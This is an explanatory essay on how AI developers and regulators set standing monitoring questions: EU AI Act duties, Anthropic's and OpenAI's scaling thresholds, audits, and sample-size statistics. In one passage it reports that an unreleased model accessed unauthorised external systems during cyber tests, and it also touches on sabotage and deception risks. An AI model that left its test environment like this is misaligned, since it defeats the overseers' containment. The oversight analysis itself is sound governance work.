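| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Equivalent duties under the EU's machinery law, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
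| Any high-risk system on the market before its date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

The exemption in the fourth row could matter more than the dates. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches its recruitment software in November 2027 could keep selling that version for years without a monitoring plan under Article 72. Developers update AI products often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives companies a reason to avoid updates that count as significant.

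### Serious incidents

Article 73 comes much closer to a question that the regulator has written. The developer must report any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single case is enough to require a report. The developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, with a fixed outer limit of two, ten or fifteen days depending on the harm.

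The answer also requires the developer to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to Osborne Clarke's text. The developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the causes. The market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

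The weak point of Article 73 is that the reporting deadline runs from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. A death is hard to miss, but a recruitment system that unlawfully rejects older applicants may run for years before anyone compares enough rejections to notice. For harms of this kind, Article 73 depends on Article 72, because only a monitoring plan with a question about age would reveal the incident, and the developer decides whether to include one.

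In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the European Commission offered draft definitions and examples to clarify what counts as a serious incident, along with a standard form for reports. It invited comments until 7 November 2025. The document gives August 2026 as the starting date because it was published before the amendment.

### The Spanish indicators

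There is no official template. The most detailed advice from a supervisor is a guide to Article 72 that AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published in December 2025. The agency developed the guide from a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements, and it has no legal force.

The guide defines an indicator more strictly than most monitoring documents do. A measurement becomes an indicator only when it has a range of acceptable values and someone has worked out what a value outside that range would mean. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL becomes an indicator once the acceptable range is set at 70 to 99 and a higher value leads to a closer look at the patient.

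An annex then offers 27 indicators in four lists, most of them with an example of an acceptable range.

| List | Number | Examples, with the suggested range |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 8 | Prediction errors (0–10%), accuracy (85–100%), waiting tasks (0–50) |
| Infrastructure | 8 | Processor use (20–90%), ambient temperature (15–30°C) |
| User actions | 6 | Logins (100–1,000 a day), places a user logs in from (1–20) |
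| Security | 5 | Failed logins (0–100 a day), unauthorised file changes (a single one is serious) |

Only four of the 27 measure whether the system's output is right: the error rate, accuracy, recall (the share of real cases that the system finds) and the F1 score, which combines two such measures. AESIA warns that these four are often impossible to obtain in real time. For example, nobody can tell on the day of a promotion whether the software chose the right employee. A team that put the annex on a dashboard would wait months for these figures, which matter most. The other 23, such as temperature and processor load, are available continuously, but all of them could stay within range while the system made bad decisions.

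An indirect indicator, such as a change in the input data, can still reveal a problem before anyone can measure a system's accuracy. In one of the guide's invented examples, a company monitors software that recommends staff for promotion. The recorded ethnic make-up of the employees shifts noticeably from its historical average, which sets off an alert. Investigators find that old data have made the system less likely to recommend people of certain ethnic groups or genders.

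AESIA suggests a control sample for the four slow indicators. The company keeps evaluating some employees by the old manual procedure and compares those decisions with the system's. Using the manual decisions as a benchmark assumes that the human resources department gets promotions right.

The suggested ranges for error rate and accuracy are inconsistent. The two figures must add up to 100%, but the range for error rate is 0 to 10%, while the range for accuracy is 85 to 100%. Suppose a refund agent gets 12% of its 40,000 monthly decisions wrong, or 4,800 decisions. Its error rate is out of range, but its accuracy of 88% is within range, so a developer could report only the accuracy and pass. The ranges are only examples, and the guide tells companies to choose indicators from their own risk assessment, but worked examples tend to become defaults.

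The lists also omit part of the guide's own definition. They have columns for the measurement and the scale, but none for what a bad value would mean. The section on documentation partly fills this gap. Under it, the developer should record the data source, normal range and related risk for each indicator, and the purpose, frequency and person responsible for each monitoring task. These are most of the parts of a well-made standing question, but they don't include the decision that would follow from the answer, because an alert only prompts the supervisors to look.

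### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act. Their developers can show how they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

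Signatories agree to keep gathering information after a model's release about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, so that they can judge whether its risks are still acceptable. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories also give independent evaluators access to the model and, for their most capable models, update their report to the Commission at least every six months.

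The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each signatory decides what level of risk it will accept and sets this out in a safety framework that it writes itself.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published on 28 October, explains that Commitment 8 of the Code requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The developer must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The analysis concentrates on the allocation of roles because it finds that this most needs clarification, and it supplies a checklist.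 Separating the owner of a risk from those who monitor it resembles the retailer's division between the manager who acts and the analyst who reports. However, a company can follow the whole checklist and still give its monitors a question that is too easy.

Incident reports are more uniform. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and these deadlines largely match those in Article 73.

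| Incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

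Developers of general-purpose models must also send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Regulators can also question a particular company after something has gone wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The 2026 amendment extends this kind of power to many AI products that a company builds on its own model. The European Parliament and Council have made the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for AI, the sole authority for these products. When the AI Office requests information, it has to explain why, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A company may decline a simple request but not a formal decision, and it risks a fine for giving misleading information in reply to either. The AI Office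 may also order a company to preserve data that the office needs to assess compliance.

A regulator's request about a past event can be much more precise than anything in a monitoring plan, because the regulator already knows what happened. But it comes late, and the company can answer only from data it has kept.

### Who should write the questions

The best argument for having regulators set the questions is that developers can choose ones they expect their systems to pass. For example, two refund agents might each make 40,000 decisions a month and get 60 wrong. Agent A wrongly pays 50 refunds and wrongly refuses 10, while agent B wrongly pays 10 and wrongly refuses 50. If A's developer monitors only wrongful refusals and B's monitors only wrongful payments, each truthfully reports 0.25 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If a regulator had told both to count every wrong decision, each would have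 reported 1.5 per 1,000 and exceeded a limit of one per 1,000. This can happen without bad faith, since each developer may have asked about the mistake it had worked hardest to prevent.

A common question also lets a retailer choosing between the agents, or an authority looking for the worst product on the market, compare results. But agents with the same error rate can cause very different losses. If an average mistake costs £40 at the clothes shop agent A serves and £400 at the electronics shop agent B serves, 60 mistakes by each agent cost £2,400 and £24,000 respectively. The common question would have to cover money as well, and each such addition makes it fit some businesses less well.

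On the other side, developers can object that the timetable of a section 522 order is too slow. It suits a hip implant, which stays the same for years, but not software that changes every few weeks. A study of the refund agent could start as late as 15 months after the order. By then the agent would have made 600,000 decisions and, at 1.5 mistakes per 1,000, 900 mistakes. The developer might also have replaced the underlying model more than once, so the study would measure a different product. The retailer, by contrast, gets an answer to its own question by the tenth of every month.

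Developers also know their systems better than regulators do. They can see that a new version handles gift orders differently and add a question the same day, while a regulator might never hear of the change. If a regulator chooses a question badly, every developer in the market will optimise for it, and the damage that Goodhart's law predicts will affect the whole industry instead of one firm.

Regulators know things that no single developer does, which weakens the argument from knowledge. The duodenoscope makers understood their instruments far better than the FDA did, but each saw mainly its own cases. The FDA had infection reports on all three brands, which suggested that the problem lay in the type of instrument and the way hospitals cleaned it. An authority that receives incident reports from every developer of recruitment software would be in a similar position.

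No study has compared the results of the two approaches for AI systems, so any preference rests on analogy. The arrangement for medicines looks the most promising of the three. The company drafts the questions using what it knows, and the regulator can require additions and must approve any removal. For harms to people who didn't choose the system, such as rejected job applicants, the regulator should also write a few questions itself, with the same denominator and threshold for every developer. Developers could still ask additional questions, and ask them sooner.

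The AI Act doesn't go that far, and the Commission's template of September 2027 is voluntary, but the template could still influence what developers write. If it has a space for missing information and another for the action to take when a threshold is crossed, a developer that uses it will have to fill them in or leave them visibly blank. An authority that reads the plan can then ask why a space is blank.

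## Questions developers derive from their own safety claims

Where the law lets a developer choose its own monitoring questions, a good source is the reasons the developer gave before release for why the system was safe enough. Some of these reasons depend on things that can change after release, such as who uses the system or how well a filter works, and monitoring can check whether those reasons still hold.

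Engineers write such reasons down in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt them.

### From an argument to a list of questions

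The refund agent's developer might claim that fraud will cost the retailer no more than £2,000 a month. It expects about 1% of the 40,000 monthly requests, or 400, to be fraudulent. A separate fraud check stops 95% of those, so the agent pays 20. At £40 each, the retailer loses £800 a month. The agent can also send money only to the card that paid for the order, so nobody can use it to empty the retailer's account.

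A developer lists every assumption in the argument for its safety claim, then removes those that cannot change after release, such as the results of past tests. It turns each remaining assumption into a question and sets a limit beyond which the argument no longer supports the claim.

| Assumption about | What the developer assumes | Standing question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | About 1% of requests are fraudulent | Were more than 2% fraudulent this month? | Staff approve refunds to new customers |
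| Safeguard | The fraud check stops 95% of them | Did it stop fewer than 94%? | The developer repairs the check, and staff approve all refunds until then |
| Capability | The agent can pay only the original card | Has any payment gone elsewhere? | The agent loses its refund permission the same day |

The developer has to set the limits in the first two rows together. Calculated separately, the limits would allow fraud to rise to 2.5% of requests, or the check to weaken to 87.5%, before losses reached £2,000. But with fraud at 2% and the check at 93%, both within those limits, the agent pays 56 fraudulent refunds, which cost £2,240. Limits of 2% and 94% keep losses to at most £1,920.

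The retailer should also ask whether fraud costs more than £2,000, but it could not tell from a loss of £2,400 what to fix. Fraud might have tripled to 3% of requests, or the share of fraud the check catches might have fallen to 85%, and either would produce 60 wrong payments. Questions about the assumptions can also give earlier warning. If fraud reaches 2.2% and the check still works as expected, the retailer loses only £1,760 but already knows that part of the argument has failed.

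Like the list of missing information in a medicine's plan, this method covers only what somebody has written down. The table leaves out the £40, so if the retailer starts selling £200 coats and fraudsters target them, 20 payments cost £4,000 while the answers to all three questions remain no. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, which means many safety arguments probably have gaps like this.

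### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, links the claims in a safety case to measurements through safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to test a particular claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. The indicator would be how often, per million miles, the car detects one too late. A value above the threshold shows that the claim is false, even if the car has not hit anyone.

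When an ordinary performance figure, such as the processor load on AESIA's list, goes out of range, the developer does not learn which of its safety claims has failed. UL 4600 links measures to safety claims, but it lets the manufacturer set the thresholds, so the test may be easy to pass.

Some safety engineers propose dynamic safety cases, which change while the system is in use. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the affected part of the argument counts as unsupported until someone repairs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for outside audits. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held. They would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and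 monitor fast-changing parts automatically.

For the refund agent, a finding that it can send refunds only to the original card would lapse the day the retailer connected it to a gift-card system. Without such a rule, the finding might stay in the file until the next annual review. Deciding which assumptions are key is difficult. If every software update cancelled every finding, a developer that changed its product weekly would never have a valid safety case, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the cancellations.

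### Anthropic's acceleration question

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a question of this kind about its own research. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in February 2026. It sets four capability thresholds and describes what a developer should be able to argue at each. For models that could sabotage sensitive work, the argument would probably combine limits on their access, tests of whether they could do irreversible damage, monitoring, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. A new model or broader permissions could undermine any of these.

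Under the policy, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the models in public use and some that only staff use, and describes their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. Anthropic has to track and disclose any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in a report. In effect, this makes "Are the safeguards we described still in place?" a standing question.

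Anthropic has already changed one of its answers. In July 2026, it rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. In the system card (a report on safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing its August Risk Report and greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The policy does not define either rating or specify any action when the rating changes from one to the other.

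Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI development so much that every other threat would arrive before anyone was ready. In February it set a numerical threshold for the question about research: a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the first. The two can differ widely, because a laboratory with twice the research effort may still have to wait for the same computers.

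Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
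- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If both triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

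The July revision also covers a hypothetical case in which chips become scarce and progress without AI help would slow to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, because two years of threefold progress (3 × 3) happen in one. Anthropic would still not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress is no faster than before and there may be little reason to expect it to speed up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

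Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model remains far from substituting for the company's research staff and that internal measures show no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

Some earlier answers relied on comparisons between models. In June, for example, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The lower scores are a good reason to think Sonnet 5 adds little, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of research, which could double without a new model if staff found better ways to use existing ones.

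The tests have also become less informative. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy evaluations are saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum, and that Anthropic now relies on impressions. Anthropic had conceded part of this in February, when it wrote that ruling out an older threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

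Compared with the retailer's question about refund errors, the policy supplies some parts of the acceleration question and leaves others open.

| Part | What the policy provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI has not doubled the rate of progress | |
| Population | "AI aggregate capabilities" | Whether this means Anthropic's models or the whole industry's |
| Indicator | An example based on effective scale | Which measure of capability counts |
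| Threshold | Twice the baseline rate | How long the doubling must last |
| Owner | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide; internal experts draft the analysis | |
| Cadence | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | The latest date on which an answer is still useful |
| Retirement | The board approves changes after consulting an outside trust | |

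The policy sets a minimum of three model generations for the historical baseline but no minimum duration for the doubling itself, and that omission could decide the answer. If progress doubled for four months and then fell back, one analyst might call it sustained and another might call it a lucky release.

### What a yes would lead to

The February rewrite changed the response to the answer more than it changed the question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, already had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Crossing it required at least the security standard of AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), one of Anthropic's sets of safeguards, which would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. The company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

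For the level below, ASL-3, it had said that if it could not provide the safeguards or an equally good interim measure, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until the security standard was in place.

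In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations.

| Situation when a model crosses the threshold | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Required safeguards before further training or deployment | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
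| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | The same | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A competitor at this level has weak safeguards | The same, but Anthropic may lower the requirement | No promise to delay |

The bottom row is awkward because it could easily describe a close race. If two companies reach the threshold within weeks of each other and one has poor security, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic would still have to analyse the risk and publish a report. If the risks that competitors create anyway were a major part of its justification for going ahead, the board and the trust would have to approve the report. Anthropic would also have to bring in an outside reviewer if cuts to the published version prevented readers from judging its conclusions.

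Anthropic made the change because it believes a careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping development alone. If one company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic treats its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry.

The old commitment was also less firm than many people assumed. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the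 AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. It leaves open whether the change will do good overall, which depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

That defence is persuasive about candour, but it doesn't restore the link between the answer and an action. Over fourteen months, Anthropic defined the threshold more exactly but became less exact about the decision that follows. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other situations too, and the current version adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead it to pause.

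### OpenAI's thresholds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve policies of this general type in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 version contains a counterpart to Anthropic's question. AI self-improvement reaches the "Critical" level if, for instance, AI produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

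This question has a fixed baseline, a rough duration and a definite decision, all of which are vaguer in Anthropic's policy. But it would trigger a response much later. A company whose research ran at three times the 2024 pace could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still been well below OpenAI's. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

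A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices fit California's and the EU's rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. Internal use matters because a safety argument can fail before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began rewriting its safety rules.

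The failed assumption was that a model under test would stay inside its test environment. A standing question could have been "Has any model under test reached a system we did not authorise?" One confirmed case would have been enough to stop the tests and any training run that relied on the same barriers.

### Questions a developer expects to pass

The objection that developers choose questions they expect to pass also applies here, because the same company writes the argument, sets the limits and usually supplies the answers. Critics add that the company can change a question that becomes difficult.

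Anthropic's record is one source of such questions. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2026 it changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help capable attackers, while the new one covers only models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review of that model's system card, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. It also objects that the system card called the change a clarification, although the policy itself called it a revision.

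The acceleration threshold may also have become harder to reach. For example, if effective scale had grown ninefold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, but sixteenfold a year in the fastest later period without much help from AI, the February wording would set the threshold at 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9), and the July wording would set it at 256-fold (16 × 16). Hundredfold growth in a year would then meet the February threshold but not the July one.

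Anthropic can reply that it learned from using the questions. Its teams had found that a three-month cycle favoured frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and the February wording of the acceleration threshold was ambiguous. A company that could never correct a badly written question would have a strong reason to publish only vague ones.

Publishing policy changes lets readers tell whether a company is correcting a limit or evading it. Anthropic releases each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect and logs the changes, so the critic could compare the two weapons thresholds. But publication doesn't stop a company from moving a limit. As a further safeguard, the company could answer both the old and new versions of a question for a year after each change. In the invented example, readers would then see a yes under the February wording next to the no under the July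 wording.

Outside evaluators offer a stronger check if they can choose what to examine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic reported that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion.

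This is useful evidence, but it falls short of an audit. METR worked without payment, which removes one source of pressure, and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft. METR also states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Tests of what a model can do are also only indirect evidence of how fast the company's research has moved.

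Brundage and colleagues propose a higher standard, under which auditors would see confidential material such as training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and could interview staff. Auditors would define their own measures and criteria instead of checking only those the company had chosen. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain business from such audits, but the argument for letting auditors choose the criteria doesn't depend on that.

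Anthropic's policy already goes some way towards this. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, the outside trust has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic also has a third party check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

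All these arrangements remain voluntary, which OpenAI and Anthropic both accept is a weakness. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. An authority with that power could send back a safety case that had no question about an assumption likely to fail.

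## How much evidence an answer needs

The refund agent loses its authority if more than 40 of its 40,000 monthly decisions (1 in 1,000) break policy. Staff can't review all 40,000, so they check a sample, and the analyst has to estimate from it how many of the unchecked decisions broke policy.

The sample should be random, because staff who no longer handle the cases no longer come across the mistakes. British hospitals would have this problem if they let software report normal chest X-rays on its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that they would lose their usual audits of discrepancies between readings, and that people report too few adverse events for those reports to replace the audits. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software has classified as normal.

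### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check n decisions and find no breach. If the true breach rate is p, each decision complies with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3 at that value, and the upper bound is about 3/n.

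This is the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 puts the bound at 1%, and the retailer needs about 3,000 clean reviews to support "below 1 in 1,000". If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most about 5% of samples that size would be clean. Because the month has only 40,000 decisions, about 2,820 reviews would strictly be enough.

If the reviewers find one breach, the analyst has to add the chances of finding none and of finding one. The bound rises to about 4.74/n, so the retailer needs about 4,740 reviews. The retailer has to choose the sample size before the reviews begin. If it plans 3,000 reviews and extends the sample to 4,740 only after finding a breach, an agent exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

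At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 250 hours, or about a week's work for seven people. Expert review takes longer. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who assessed medical notes and wrote the scoring criteria took a median of 18 minutes per case. At that speed, 3,000 cases would take 900 hours.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every breach. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently check 80 test conversations with a food-ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a genuine defect. If its reviewers catch only 80% of breaches, the retailer needs 3,750 clean reviews instead of 3,000.

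### Results that leave the question open

A sample of 3,000 can also fail to settle the question.

| Breaches found in 3,000 reviews | What the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 to 6 | Neither |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 1 in 1,000 |

The retailer has to decide before launch what happens in the middle row. If the agent keeps its authority only after a clean sample, a good agent will usually lose it, because even an agent with half the permitted breach rate produces a clean sample only about one month in five. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a wide upper bound, which can trigger the fallback even when the risk is safe. But if the retailer acts only on seven or more breaches, an agent with twice the permitted rate has about a 60% chance of passing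 in any given month.

The choice should depend on which mistake is worse. Staff approval would cost the retailer far more than the breaches do, so the retailer can reasonably leave the agent in place while collecting more evidence. If the question were whether the agent discloses customers' addresses, requiring a clean sample would make more sense.

### Replacing reviewers with a classifier

A cheaper option is an automatic classifier, a program that reads every decision and flags those that seem to break policy. Its sensitivity is the share of real breaches it flags, and its specificity is the share of proper decisions it leaves alone. With 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity and a true breach rate of 0.1%, a month looks like this:

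| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Proper decisions | 400 | 39,560 | 39,960 |
| All decisions | 436 | 39,564 | 40,000 |

The classifier flags 1.09% of decisions, and only 8% of those are breaches. Proper decisions are so common that a 1% error rate on them produces eleven times as many flags as the breaches do. A manager who mistook the flag rate for the breach rate would think the agent committed breaches eleven times as often as it does.

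The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests, estimates the true rate from the flag rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. The flag rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

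true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But suppose specificity is 98.5% and the analyst still believes it is 99%. The classifier now flags 1.59% of decisions, and the formula gives 0.66%, about 6.6 times the true rate. The retailer would think there had been about 265 breaches when there were 40, and would withdraw the agent's authority because the analyst's figure for specificity was off by half a percentage point. If specificity were actually 99.5%, the formula would give a negative number.

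Measuring specificity precisely enough to fix this takes far too many cases. Reviewers would have to check about 190,000 proper decisions by hand, nearly five months of the agent's work, to keep this source of error within 0.5 breaches per 1,000 decisions.

Published studies have run into the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one film catalogue from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a specificity of 96.8% from 94 cases and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flag rate is below 3.2%. That is sensible for a common event, but at that specificity a 0.1% event rate would be impossible to tell from zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable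 when the classifier does little better than guessing, because the denominator is then small.

The correction fails completely if the classifier flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check on Zhang, Wang and Lei's ordering agent reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that judged them wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check never used the notes and failed a conversation only for technical errors or under a few fixed rules. The three researchers, who work for the company Lumivate, used generated conversations that overrepresented difficult cases, so the figures don't apply to ordinary customers. The case still gives a retailer reason to test its classifier on known breaches before trusting a report that there were none.

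### Combining machine flags with human checks

Prediction-powered inference needs no prior estimate of the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Reviewers check a random sample of decisions that the classifier has also read, and the analyst uses the difference between the reviewers' rate and the classifier's rate in that sample to correct the classifier's figure for the whole month. Suppose the classifier flags 1.09% of the month's decisions. In a sample of 3,000, it flags 33 (1.1%) and reviewers find three breaches (0.1%). The classifier overstated the rate in the sample by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for the month is 0.09%.

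Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) build a monitoring method on this idea in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The method requires no assumption about the quality of the machine labels, and the analyst can adjust how much weight the labels get. But the benefit would be small for the refund agent. Because 92% of the flags are false, even the best weighting would add only about as much information as 200 extra reviews.

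The retailer would do better to have people check every flagged decision and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the agent commits 20 breaches in a month. The classifier flags 18 of them along with about 400 proper decisions, and reviewers check all 418. The total could exceed 40 only if at least 23 breaches remained among the unflagged decisions. If reviewers found no breaches in a random sample of about 4,840 unflagged decisions, they could rule that out with 95% confidence. Only two breaches actually remain, so the sample has a 77% chance of containing none. A simple random sample of all decisions, with the same total of about 5,260 checks, would clear this agent only 24% of the time.

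This works even if the classifier is worse than the retailer thinks, because the random sample also covers cases the classifier misses. A bad classifier only makes the work less efficient. A classifier built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, which is another reason to sample the unflagged cases.

### Testing every month

So far the retailer has tested a single month, but a standing question comes up again every month. Suppose the agent's true rate is exactly at the limit and each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, wrongly showing a rate above the limit. Over a year of twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The chance is even higher for an analyst who checks a dashboard every day and acts on the first bad figure.

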